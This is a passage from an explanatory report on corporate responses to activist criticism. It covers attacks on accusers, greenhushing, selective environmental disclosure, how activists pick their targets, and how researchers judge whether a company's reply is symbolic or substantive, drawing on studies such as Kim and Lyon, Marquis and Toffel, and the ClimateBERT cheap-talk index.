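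Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The trial therefore did not settle whether the restructuring had broken OpenAI's founding commitments, a question many of the nonprofits also wanted answered.

### When attacking the accuser works

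Attacking someone's motives can be persuasive. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Barnes and colleagues showed 439 students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims, each followed by criticism of the evidence, the scientist or both. Criticism of the scientist could reduce belief in a claim about as much as criticism of the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest reduced belief about as much as alleged fraud.

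That helps explain why companies ask who funds their critics, but it doesn't show that a company gains by asking. The scientists in the experiment could not reply, and the criticism did not come from a company they had accused. Readers may trust an accused company less because it has an obvious interest in the dispute. Tests of crisis communication theory don't settle the question either, because the theory groups attacking the accuser with plain denial.

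Court cases are a rougher guide. A company is in its strongest position when it can prove the accusation is false. In 2007 Procter & Gamble won $19.25 million from four former distributors for its competitor Amway, who had spread a rumour linking Procter & Gamble to Satanism. It could show that the rumour was false and that the people spreading it had something to gain. A legal threat is also more likely to work if it stays private and the critic has no lawyer, whether or not the critic is right.

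The tactic tends to backfire when the company is much larger than its opponent and the opponent makes the attack public. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer who had included her house in an online survey of the eroding California coast. Six people, including two of her lawyers, had downloaded the picture before the lawsuit, and hundreds of thousands visited the site over the next month. The court dismissed her case under the state's anti-SLAPP law. OpenAI's subpoenas also drew criticism from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

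Bad publicity of this kind may still help a company if it draws attention away from something worse. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, wanted the attorney general to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, complained to Field that people were now discussing the subpoenas instead of the assets.

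## Why do some companies go quiet about their good conduct?

A company that sues its critics tells the public where it stands. Silence is harder to interpret because companies keep quiet about different things for different reasons. Suppose the clothing company accused of letting a supplier lock in the night shift says nothing for a year.

| What it keeps quiet about | Example | What the silence may mean |
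|---|---|---|
| An accusation | It never replies to the report about the locked doors | It is guilty, is still finding out, or expects the story to fade |
| A real achievement | It has raised wages at its other factories but tells no customers | It fears looking like a hypocrite, or thinks customers don't care |
| A poor result | It stops publishing its suppliers' accident rates, which have got worse | It has something to hide |

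When the achievement or goal is environmental, keeping quiet about it is called greenhushing. From outside, greenhushing can look just like hiding a poor result. If a page about factory conditions disappears from the company's website, a reader can't tell whether the company has stopped boasting or started concealing. (An AI developer that releases a model without the usual safety document creates the same puzzle.)

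Ignoring an accusation is normal, as Brendel and colleagues found. Greenhushing is stranger, because companies employ public relations departments to do the opposite.

### When a true claim costs more than it earns

A public claim of good conduct gives critics something to compare with the rest of a company's record. For example, an imaginary paper company might have a certificate for good forestry but also own a mill that pollutes a river. Advertising the certificate would add $1 million in profit. If the company stays silent, there is a 5 percent chance of a campaign about the river, which would cost it $4 million. If it advertises, the chance rises to 20 percent because campaigners have a better story, and the cost rises to $8 million because the company also looks hypocritical.

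| | Gain from the claim | Chance of a campaign | Cost of a campaign | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $0 | 5% | $4 million | −$0.2 million |
| Advertise | $1 million | 20% | $8 million | −$0.6 million |

The company is $400,000 better off staying silent, even though its certificate is genuine. Advertising the certificate would be profitable only if the chance of a campaign were then below 15 percent. A rival with the same certificate but no polluting mill might face a chance of 8 percent. The rival would advertise, because it could expect to gain $360,000 by doing so.

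In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) formally model an activist who can investigate a company and punish it for publicising good news while hiding bad news. In their model, more pressure from activists deters exaggeration but also leads some companies to disclose less.

Some managers may stay quiet without making any such calculation. Lyon and Maxwell quote one who said in a survey, "We don't want to go out thumping our chests," and preferred to let people draw their own conclusions. The manager may have been modest, or may have been politely describing the same fear.

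### The certificate that companies did not advertise

Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies that did not publicize a certification they had earned. The certification was membership in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a stock index that selects companies for their environmental and social records. Campaigns against companies led them to go silent about their membership, according to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, even though membership should be attractive to advertise because it is an outsider's judgement rather than the company's own. Carlos and Lewis interpret the silence as a way to avoid looking hypocritical.

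The silence was only partial. The index publishes its list of members, so any investor could still look up a company that chose not to draw attention to its membership.

This seems to contradict McDonnell and King's finding that boycotted companies issue more press releases about their good works. The most likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different claims. Campaigners against river pollution will find little to criticise in a press release about a literacy programme, but they can question how the company won a sustainability award, so publicising the award is much riskier. A company under attack may therefore talk more about its good works in general but less about the subject of the accusation.

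As with boycotts, it is harder to be sure that the campaigns caused the change. A company that has just spilled oil might keep quiet about a sustainability award even without an activist campaign.

### Exaggeration and modesty among electric utilities

To show that a company understates its achievements, researchers need to know what it really achieved. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, calculated this for American electric utilities. From 1995 to 2003, utilities could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary government registry with very loose rules. They also had to tell a federal regulator how much fuel they burned, and a company officer and an outside accountant had to certify those figures. Power stations had no practical way to capture carbon dioxide at the time, so the researchers could work out emissions from the fuel figures.

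The researchers compared the two sets of figures for 54 utilities, with 396 yearly observations in all. If R is the reduction that a utility reported and A is the actual reduction, their measure is

(R − A) / R.

A utility that reports cutting 100,000 tonnes but cuts 80,000 scores 20 percent, which counts as greenwashing (making a company or product look better for the environment than it is). One that reports cutting 100,000 but cuts 130,000 scores −30 percent, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwashing" or undue modesty. The average score was 2.5 percent, but the standard deviation was 54 percentage points. Many reports were roughly accurate, and the large errors went in both directions.

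Growing utilities exaggerated more. Kim and Lyon think this is because they needed permits to expand and wanted regulators to think well of them. Modesty was linked to pressure from investors. Some states deregulated their electricity markets in these years, which ended the guaranteed fair return on investment and left utilities more exposed to their shareholders. A utility's score fell by about 13 percentage points when its markets were deregulated. In deregulated markets, each $100 million drop in profit lowered the score by about another 1.6 points. Shareholders may see environmental spending as a waste of their money. Kim and Lyon cite research in which share prices fell by about 1 percent after companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

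Outside scrutiny made the reports more accurate. Output growth of 10 percent raised a utility's score by about 6.3 points in a state with no members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, but by about 2.3 points in a state with the average number. (The effects given in the paper's text are a hundred times larger, apparently because growth recorded as a fraction was read as a percentage.) Scrutiny also reduced modesty, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated effect of profits is more than eight times as large in the model that includes the Sierra Club as in the simpler one, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

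Some of the exaggeration may have been honest, because the registry allowed utilities to report single projects. Suppose a utility replaces an old coal unit and truthfully reports saving 100,000 tonnes, while new customers add 150,000 tonnes elsewhere. Its total emissions have risen by 50,000 tonnes, so A is −50,000 and the score is 150 percent. Kim and Lyon adjusted for changes in total emissions and found no significant difference between utilities that reported projects and those that reported for the whole company, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

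These results may be compatible with those of Carlos and Lewis, even though scrutiny made utilities more candid and index members quieter. Kim and Lyon looked only at utilities that had joined the registry. Their earlier study found that utilities were less likely to join in states with many Sierra Club members. It also found that utilities in the registry increased their emissions overall while reporting reductions, whereas those outside it cut theirs. Scrutiny may well make some companies report more accurately and persuade others to stay silent.

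### Small hotels that tell the auditor but not the guest

Greenhushing can happen without pressure from activists. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2016), in *Greenhushing*, studied 31 small tourism businesses in the Peak District, a national park in England. Each business had been audited for a local environmental award, so the researchers could check which of the actions recorded in the audit also appeared on its website. The websites mentioned only 30 percent of these actions, and only one website mentioned climate change.

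When the businesses did mention their good conduct, they often presented it as a benefit to the guest. For example, a hotel can recommend the bus because it saves fuel or because passengers get a better view of the hills, and marketing research suggests that most customers respond better to the second reason. Font and colleagues conclude that owners were trying to avoid making guests feel guilty on holiday and to protect themselves from cynical customers, who might call them hypocrites or suspect that a green hotel was a worse one.

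The figure of 30 percent probably overstates how much the owners deliberately hid. An audit covers everything, including details like the light bulbs in the laundry, and no hotel would list all of it on its home page. These businesses had also volunteered for an environmental audit, so they may have had more to leave out than most. But the interviews suggest that some owners did not want to stay quiet. According to Travindy's *Greenhushing*, a summary of the research, owners feared sounding preachy, and few were confident they could write persuasively. They responded well when the researchers showed them more creative ways to describe what they did.

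### Do companies disclose less after an accusation?

An earlier version of *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, by Brendel and colleagues, reported that companies disclosed less environmental information after activists accused them of environmental greenwashing. The July 2026 version omits this result, and Brendel and colleagues now use a disclosure score only to adjust their other estimates.

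Some of the new results point the other way. Companies accused of misleading claims about waste became 3.3 percentage points more likely than similar companies to report efforts to reduce it, although their hazardous waste did not fall significantly. Those accused over biodiversity became 8 points more likely to report on their effects on it. (The new version also weakens the evidence that accused companies shift emissions to their suppliers. Measured per dollar of revenue, supply-chain emissions no longer rise by a statistically significant amount.)

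Researchers may drop a result because it failed a new test or because a journal wanted a shorter paper, so its absence doesn't prove it wrong, but a dropped result is a poor basis for any firm conclusion. Even a confirmed fall in what companies publish would be ambiguous, because a company that publishes less may have deleted a false claim, hidden an achievement or withheld a bad figure. The public loses useful information in the last two cases.

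Accused companies may also learn where it is risky to make claims. Brendel and colleagues could identify the disputed material in 1,078 accusations. Of these, 522 concerned labels, packaging or advertisements, and only 5 concerned a sustainability report. A company could avoid many such accusations by removing claims from its packaging and advertisements while still publishing them in a report that few customers open. The Peak District hotels similarly told the auditor about good conduct that they had not mentioned to their guests.

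### Political hostility and stricter rules

Fear of looking hypocritical doesn't explain every recent silence, because some companies face people who object to the good work itself. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make contractors certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and to identify large companies and other institutions for possible investigation. A company that advertises such a programme may now attract investigators even if it runs the programme exactly as described, so improving its record would not protect it. Hotels face a milder version of this problem. *The impact of the Green Claims Directive for sustainable hospitality* (Font, 2024) attributes their greenhushing to fear of criticism from both environmentally conscious and anti-green customers.

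A fall in how often companies use words such as "diversity" or "climate" in their annual reports is better evidence about their language than about their conduct. The count falls whether a company has cancelled a programme, renamed it or carried on with it quietly.

In Europe the pressure comes partly from consumer law. The European Union adopted stricter rules against vague and unsupported environmental claims in 2024, and member states had to write them into national law by 27 March 2026. FTI Consulting's *When Sustainability Claims Become Evidence* reports that the European Commission opened proceedings in June against 20 states that had not done so. It also warns that companies can use accusations of greenwashing against their competitors, which is plausible, though FTI sells advice to companies worried about such accusations.

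Some of the silence that stricter rules produce will be harmless. If a hotel deletes the words "eco-friendly" because it can't say what they mean, its guests lose nothing. The rules do more harm when a small business has a true claim but can't afford to prove it.

Surveys suggest that greenhushing is fairly common, though they are weak evidence. BusinessGreen's *'Greenhushing'* reports that nearly a quarter of medium and large businesses in Great Britain admitted to doing more for the environment in the past year than they communicated. Earthwatch, an environmental charity, commissioned the research. Greenhushing is also a flattering thing to admit, because it implies that the company does good work it doesn't publicize, so managers who report it may simply have a generous view of their company.

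### What silence costs activists and customers

The Conversation's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) suggests that greenhushing could be as dangerous as greenwashing. That seems too strong, because a company that quietly cuts its emissions has still cut them, whereas a greenwasher may have done nothing.

Silence makes it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. Economists have long argued that if honest disclosure is cheap, good companies will disclose and customers can assume the worst about the rest. Imagine ten hotels in a valley, of which four treat their sewage properly. If all four say so, a guest who avoids the silent hotels will never choose a polluter. If three of the four go quiet, nine hotels are silent and three of them are clean. The guest must then either avoid three clean hotels or accept a two-in-three chance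 that a silent one pollutes. The polluters benefit most, because guests can't distinguish them from the clean hotels that stay quiet.

Activists lose information too. They can't hold a company to a target it never announced, or point to a quiet success as proof that its rivals could do the same. Good practices may also spread more slowly, because rivals can't easily copy what they haven't heard about. Ben Lewis, one of the two researchers who studied the sustainability index, told the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that when prominent companies such as Walmart adopt such practices, "that's when they really take off".

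In a post for the LSE Business Review, Carlos and Lewis warn activists that monitoring a company may stifle the practices they want to encourage. Their evidence is about publicity, so it doesn't show that companies abandoned the practices. A manager who gets no credit for an expensive programme may find it harder to defend, but that is a guess. The warning also doesn't justify leaving false claims unchallenged. But activists who investigate only the companies that make claims give the others a reason to keep quiet. Investigating silent companies as well could weaken that reason.

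## Do these replies keep activists away?

Scholars have hypothesized both that good publicity attracts activists and that it keeps them away. A company that hides a genuine certificate because it fears a campaign is assuming the first, while one that answers a boycott with press releases about literacy is probably assuming the second.

According to the insurance hypothesis, good works earn goodwill that a company can draw on when something goes wrong. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, offered a rigorous version of what he called a simple argument, "good deeds earn chits". People who already think well of a company judge a lapse less harshly, so an attack does less harm, and activists who foresee this may choose another target. (Executives who feel "buffered" by their company's record presumably reason this way.)

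According to the attraction hypothesis, good works make a company better known and easier to accuse of hypocrisy, so activists who want attention will prefer to target it over a little-known company.

Both can be right, because an attack can become both more likely and less harmful. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of facing a campaign that would cost it $5 million, so its expected annual loss is $500,000. If its good works reduce the cost of a campaign to $3 million but raise the chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $600,000. The company is worse off, even though its good works provided some insurance. It would have gained only if the chance had stayed below about 17 percent.

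A reply might prevent new campaigns, end the current one sooner, or limit the damage among customers and investors. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

### Which companies do activists choose?

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. They found that the more good works a company had announced in the previous six months, and the better its reputation, the more likely it was to face a boycott. King and McDonnell argue that a responsible image makes inconsistent behaviour more noticeable, and that activists pick reputable companies to draw attention to their cause.

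In 1999 Global Exchange, a human rights group that wanted the coffee industry to adopt fair trade practices, targeted Starbucks. The group's fair trade director, Deborah James, said that Starbucks's claim to be socially responsible "opens the door for us to target them" (quoted in Amer and Bonardi, 2023, *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*). But a famous company can become a target without making such a claim. Activists went after Nike in the 1990s because it led its industry, although many of its competitors also relied on sweatshops.

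Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the boycott study for the law site Jotwell in 2013, found the result for reputation unsurprising but the result for announcements troubling, because if responsible companies attract the boycotts, irresponsible ones feel little pressure to improve. She also allowed that announcements may be a poor guide to conduct and that activists may see through them. Counting announcements can't show which reading is right, because a company can make many announcements without acting responsibly.

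Chiu and Kolstad (2025), in *NGO campaign responses to corporate environmental policies and practices*, studied words and conduct separately. They examined how the number of negative NGO campaigns against a company varied with its environmental policies and with its carbon dioxide emissions. Companies with better policies faced more campaigns, and so did companies with higher emissions. They write that NGOs target companies that are "big on words and/or bad in practice", and conclude that investing in policy alone may be counterproductive for a company that wants to deflect NGOs. They also found that NGOs' strategies depend on their power and their home country, so the average may be a poor guide to what a particular group will do.

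The result for emissions makes Gilad's worry less serious, since heavy polluters do not escape attention. The result for policies is harder to interpret. Some companies adopt policies because activists have already attacked them, as the research on board committees suggests, and activists who attacked once may well return. In that case, companies with policies would face more campaigns even if the policies did not attract them.

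Theory does not give a clear prediction either. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* models an activist choosing between companies in different industries. The activist tends to pick the company with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation. A preference for weak reputations is the opposite of what King and McDonnell found. Sensitivity fits their result better, because a company that has spent heavily on its image has more to lose. Sensitivity also explains why activists often campaign against a well-known shop instead of the supplier that does the harm.

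Amer and Bonardi think that a good environmental record both protects a company from activists and attracts them, and that the balance depends on how the record compares with others in the industry. A company with a very poor record gains little from a first improvement, because few people believe it has changed. A company with an excellent record gains little further protection from improving and becomes a more attractive target. They expect only companies in the middle to find it worthwhile to improve when activists attack a competitor.

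They tested this on the 350 largest companies listed in London, using environmental scores from 2001 to 2011, and the results supported the prediction. Part of the pattern may arise because a company that already scores over 90 out of 100 has little room to improve. More importantly, the test concerns how managers behave when they see a threat, and it doesn't show that the companies that improved had fewer attacks afterwards.

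### How much does an attack hurt?

The evidence that good works act as insurance is better when the outcome measured is damage to the company. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, studied whether earlier good works protect shareholders when a company suffers a negative event. Good works aimed at society at large gave some protection, but those aimed at trading partners did not. Godfrey and colleagues reason that good works lead people to think well of a company and so judge it less harshly.

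This result is awkward for anyone who wants companies to fix the problem they are criticized for. If it applied to the clothing company whose supplier locks in its night-shift workers, a scholarship fund for strangers would protect shareholders better than fairer contracts with suppliers. One possible reason is that people see a gift to strangers as generous but think a company treats its suppliers well because it is good for business.

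Amer and Bonardi cite work by Minor and Morgan, also from 2011, for the similar idea that a company can build up goodwill that later protects its profits. But they also report Minor's finding that spending more on good works than other responsible companies did not seem to bring any additional protection.

These findings concern good works that came before the bad news. They are weak evidence that a company can help itself by starting to publicise its charity after a boycott begins, when the audience has an obvious reason to suspect its motives.

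An experiment on online protests comes closer to testing replies. Researchers recruited 201 people who regularly drank milk and asked which brand they bought. Most then saw an imitation of a well-known environmental group's website, which accused the brand's maker of contributing to rainforest destruction by buying cattle feed that contained palm kernels. Some went straight to a questionnaire, while others first read a news item with the company's reply. A control group answered the questionnaire without seeing any accusation.

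| What people read after the accusation | Attitude to the company | Environmental image | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Worse | Worse | Lower |
| The company agrees to the demand | Worse | Worse | No significant difference |
| The company offers to discuss it | Worse | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The company hits back | Worse | Worse | Lower |
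| The company refuses to comment | Worse | Worse | Lower |

(All comparisons are with the control group. The article's discussion section gives agreement as the reply that spared the environmental image, but the statistical results give discussion.)

The two conciliatory replies improved people's willingness to buy the milk more than their opinion of the company. Refusing to comment did the most harm, leaving people with a worse attitude than the accusation alone did. This might be a warning for companies that rarely answer NGOs, although a real company's silence is less noticeable than a news item reporting that it declined to comment.

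Each group had only about 33 people, so a real drop in willingness to buy could have gone undetected. "No significant difference" therefore does not mean that the reply repaired all the damage. The researchers measured intention with a single question, minutes after the accusation, and did not track later purchases. They also did not test a prosocial claim about an unrelated issue, the kind of reply that became more common after boycotts.

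The same researchers examined 116 real online protests against listed companies between 1998 and 2011. Over the eleven days around the start of a protest, share prices fell 0.84 percent relative to what would be expected from the market's movements. The researchers chose eleven days because that period gave the statistically strongest result, and choosing a period this way tends to exaggerate an effect. They did not test whether the companies' replies reduced the fall.

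### Does a reply end the campaign?

Egorov and Harstad (2017) built a model in which companies restrain their own behaviour to prevent or end a boycott. Without an active regulator, this kind of activism benefits activists and harms companies. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to head off regulation, and the activism benefits companies and harms activists. The model gives a reason to expect that real restraint will end a boycott, but no reason to expect that a press release will, unless activists mistake it for real restraint.

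The tuna campaigners avoided that mistake by turning down StarKist's partial offers and holding out for their whole demand. But even a full concession may not end the protests. In *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, Piazza and Perretti (2020) studied protests against American nuclear power plants from 1960 to 1995. Antinuclear protest increased when a company cancelled a reactor, which was a substantial victory for the activists. It declined when a company completed one, and activists turned to other causes.

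Two campaigns show the two outcomes. In 1958 the utility Pacific Gas & Electric announced a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village in California with no history of activism. A coalition of ranchers, students, musicians and others fought it for six years, and the company cancelled the plant in 1964. This victory helped to start a national movement. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, protesters failed to stop a plant for which the government had issued a permit in 1976, and it began operating in 1990. (Later activists copied their methods, including the AIDS campaigners who occupied the headquarters of federal health agencies.)

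Piazza and Perretti think that success emboldens activists. But companies may have cancelled reactors where opposition was already growing, in which case protest might have increased anyway. The study also doesn't imply that companies in general should hold out, because a finished reactor is very hard to undo, which leaves protesters with less to gain by carrying on. A company that buys tuna decides what to buy every week, so protesters still have a reason to boycott it for as long as the purchases continue.

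Managers worry that giving in to one activist group will encourage others. According to Amer and Bonardi, Starbucks managers knew in 2000 that giving in to Global Exchange could mark the company as an "easy target". McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that this fear is justified, but that strong resistance also attracts activists. They expect activists to prefer either the most receptive companies, which will probably concede, or the most resistant, which provoke the anger that helps activists recruit supporters. They expect companies in between to face the fewest attacks.

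Some observers had noticed companies excluding more shareholder proposals from their ballots. In a footnote to their earlier study of board committees and CSR reports, McDonnell and colleagues suggested that these companies had perhaps become more open to activists, received a large number of proposals as a result, and were becoming less open again.

Staying silent does not clearly keep activists away either. Brendel and colleagues found that companies received more shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues after an NGO accused them of making misleading claims, and most of those companies had not replied in the press. The accusation itself may have alerted shareholders, regardless of how the company responded.

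### Partners and industry-wide promises

The evidence is most encouraging for companies that work with activists instead of talking about good works. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) followed relations between 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. Companies that collaborated with a well-connected group, or with one known for confrontation, later faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from other groups too. Criticism from the media and others also declined.

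A well-connected group can recommend the company to its allies. A confrontational group has a reputation for independence, so its willingness to work with the company is more convincing than anything the company could say for itself. But friendly companies might already have more partners and fewer enemies. Odziemkowska and McDonnell tried to correct for this by using differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to the conflict. Their result still doesn't show whether the companies had changed the conduct that activists disliked, or whether other groups merely trusted a partner's judgement.

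Weak promises may work better when activists want a law. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with activists, officials and voters. In one example, people said how much they supported a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then learned that either half or all of the companies in the industry had voluntarily agreed to use packaging with either 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and reconsidered the ban.

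Even modest promises reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company took part. In Malhotra's (2019) simulations, supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases if companies promised nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry made the weaker promise, and 4 percent if it made the stronger one. Most of the benefit to companies therefore came from acting together, and Malhotra concedes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

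These experiments measured demand for regulation, so they don't show that a company with a weak promise will avoid a boycott. The conservation organisation Audubon helped with the study of activists, and people reached through Audubon may be easier to satisfy than those who organise boycotts.

### Activists choose targets, and companies choose replies

Apart from the experiments, nearly all of this research is hard to interpret because activists choose companies that are famous, vulnerable or badly behaved, and companies choose their replies partly by how dangerous the campaign looks. A simple comparison can therefore make a reply that has no effect look harmful.

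Suppose 100 weak campaigns last two months each and 100 strong ones last ten months each, regardless of how the companies respond. The companies make prosocial claims in response to 20 of the weak campaigns and 80 of the strong ones.

| | Weak campaigns | Strong campaigns | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company makes prosocial claims | 20 | 80 | 8.4 months |
| Company makes none | 80 | 20 | 3.6 months |

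The claims appear to prolong campaigns by almost five months, even though they have no effect. The bias can also make useless replies look effective, if companies reply only when they expect to win.

A better study of replies would start with a list of campaigns, record what each company said and did each week, and follow every campaign until the activists stopped. Because companies choose how to reply, researchers could compare them by the dates of their annual CSR reports, which contain dozens of prosocial claims. Some companies will have a report scheduled for a week after an attack, while others will not have one due for ten months. If activists had not timed their attacks around the reports, a difference in how long the campaigns lasted would be good evidence about the effect of the claims, but not about the effect of denials or apologies.

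To test whether public statements deter new campaigns, researchers could show activists profiles of companies that behave the same way but differ in how much they say publicly, and ask which they would target. Malhotra and colleagues have shown that activists will take part in experiments, but the companies they choose on a questionnaire may differ from those their organisations have the resources to target.

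Nobody seems to have followed the same campaigns over time after a symbolic reply. Piazza and Perretti followed protests after a company decided to cancel a reactor, but that is a substantive reply. Researchers would also need to find out why each campaign stopped, because activists sometimes run out of money or move on. The animal campaign group Viva! demonstrated against Marks and Spencer over duck farming in 2004 and aimed its 2009 Christmas campaign at Sainsbury's, another British retailer. That change of target may have had nothing to do with what Marks and Spencer said.

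## How can one tell a symbolic reply from a substantive one?

A reply is substantive if the conduct under attack changes, so the best test is to check that conduct. When activists accuse the clothing company of letting a supplier lock in its night shift, somebody could visit the factory after midnight and try the doors. But outsiders can seldom do that, and on the day of the reply there may be no change to see yet. Instead, they have to rely at first on the reply itself, later on what the company reports, and after some years on whether it kept its promises.

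### Six questions about a single reply

| Question | A reassuring answer from the clothing company | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the accusation? | It talks about the locked doors | It may talk about them only to change the subject |
| Does it name a dated and measurable act? | "Every supplier will remove its locks by 1 March" | The date may be decades away, or the act trivial |
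| Does it cost the company something? | It pays for new fire exits | Useful acts can be free, and useless ones expensive |
| Does it bind the company? | Workers can claim compensation if the locks return | The company may be able to rewrite the contract |
| Does it allow outside checking? | Inspectors chosen by a union can arrive at night | The supplier may hear that they are coming |
| Would it have happened anyway? | No law or earlier plan required it | Outsiders may not know about the plan |

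A reply that ignores the accusation is symbolic, even if it does well on the other questions. For example, a company accused of keeping its doors locked could make a dated, expensive and audited promise to build a school without unlocking them. When a company truthfully denies an accusation, the only questions that matter much are whether the denial addresses the accusation and whether outsiders can check it.

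A cheap reply is not necessarily insincere, and it is easy to give cost too much weight when judging a reply. Unlocking a door costs nothing and might save hundreds of lives, while a national advertising campaign about worker safety costs millions and might save nobody.

Cost is useful evidence of sincerity mainly when a promise would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) point out in *Measuring climate credibility?* that counting how often a company mentions the climate can't establish this. Suppose the clothing company promises to pay its workers $10 million if inspectors find a locked door within a year. If it plans to remove the locks and sees a 5 percent chance that inspectors will find a locked door anyway, the promise has an expected cost of $500,000. If it plans to leave them on and sees an 80 percent chance of getting caught, the expected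 cost is $8 million. A $10 million advertising campaign would cost the same in either case, so the public couldn't use it to judge whether the company was sincere.

Whether the change would have happened anyway affects who deserves credit for it. If the government had already ordered the locks off by June, the workers will be just as safe, but neither the activists nor the company deserves much credit. With data on hundreds of companies, researchers can use difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened without the attack. For a single reply, the best evidence is usually a document from before the attack, such as a law, a budget or a building contract.

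### Reporting the small harms and omitting the large one

A company can mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou devised a way to measure this. They compare the share of a company's environmental harms that it reports with the share of the total damage that the reported harms cause.

Imagine a company with four harms:

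| Harm | Share of the damage | Does the company report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste water | 70% | No |
| Greenhouse gases | 20% | Yes |
| Packaging waste | 5% | Yes |
| Dust | 5% | Yes |

The company reports three harms out of four, which gives an "absolute disclosure ratio" of 75 percent. Those three cause 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 percent of the damage, which is its "weighted disclosure ratio". The measure of selective disclosure is the first minus the second:

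75% − 30% = 45 percentage points.

A positive score means the company reports mostly its smaller harms. If it reported only the waste water, it would score 25 − 70 = −45.

Marquis and Toffel applied the formula to 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They bought the data from Trucost, a firm that puts a dollar value on environmental damage (at the time it priced a tonne of greenhouse gas at $31). Trucost counted a harm as reported only if the company gave a number for its worldwide operations, so a company got no credit for admitting that it released arsenic if it didn't say how much.

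The average score was −10 points, so the typical company reported a larger share of its damage than of its harms. Scores were about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of additional environmental damage. Marquis and Toffel think this is because heavy polluters expect people to examine their reports. The relationship was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person, which fits that explanation, although the number of groups had no effect on the average company. The formula may also contribute, because greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in steel and cement, and a steelmaker that reports only those gets a low score. The study adjusts for broad industry, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

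The paper misleadingly describes companies without a foreign stock listing as nearly twice as selective as those with one, because the first group scored −5.1 and the second −10.6. Both scores are below zero, so neither group was selective on average, and their ratio is meaningless. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was only 2.7 points.

A low score also doesn't mean that a company reports a lot. A company that reports nothing scores zero, the same as one that reports everything. If the company in the table stopped reporting packaging and dust, its score would fall from 45 to 5 (25 − 20), even though the public would know less. Anyone using the score should therefore also look at the weighted ratio.

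Trucost also estimated damage largely from a company's revenue in each industry, so its estimate might still include a large harm from waste water that the company had cleaned up. The measure is also of disclosure, and a company can disclose its pollution in full without reducing it. Marquis and Toffel add that they could not observe motives, and some companies may have left out their worst harms through inattention.

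### Counting vague promises

Reading thousands of annual reports by hand would take years, so researchers have trained language models to do it. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, built a "cheap talk index" this way. Their model, ClimateBERT, learned from about two million paragraphs on climate. It finds the passages in which a company describes a climate commitment or action and sorts them into specific and vague. "We will cut our factories' emissions by 30 percent by 2030" is specific, and "we are committed to a greener future" is vague. The index is

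vague commitments / all commitments.

A company with ten commitments, four of them vague, scores 0.4.

The researchers applied the model to 14,584 annual reports from large companies. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that commitments became nearly 20 percent more common between 2010 and 2020, while vague ones increased by almost 80 percent relative to specific ones. Companies singled out for pressure by Climate Action 100+, a large investor group, scored somewhat lower for vagueness. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary standard for climate reporting did not score lower and may have been vaguer than others, so signing up to a standard is weak evidence of a specific plan.

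Companies with more bad environmental news also made vaguer commitments, according to a presentation by Bingler and colleagues. This is consistent with companies using vague commitments to restore their image. But the presentation compared news and commitments from the same year, so it doesn't show which came first.

The presentation concludes that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more, but the evidence is mixed. There was no significant relationship between cheap talk and emissions growth from 2010 to 2020 as a whole. There was one from 2017 to 2020, mainly for total emissions, which include Scope 3, the least reliable figures. For Scopes 1 and 2, the relationship in those later years was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

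A high score can also have an innocent cause. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, calculated the index for 50 large companies in the euro area. The median rose from 0.550 to 0.592 after the European Union made detailed sustainability reports compulsory. The authors mention legal caution and standard templates as possible reasons. (They had only one year of data under the new rules and no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise.)

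Since the index is a ratio, it can rise even when a company keeps all its specific commitments. If the company with four vague commitments and six specific ones adds ten vague sentences, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The index also leaves out companies that act without making promises. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), another study that used language models, found that 42.9 percent of companies with no explicit climate commitment still reported specific actions.

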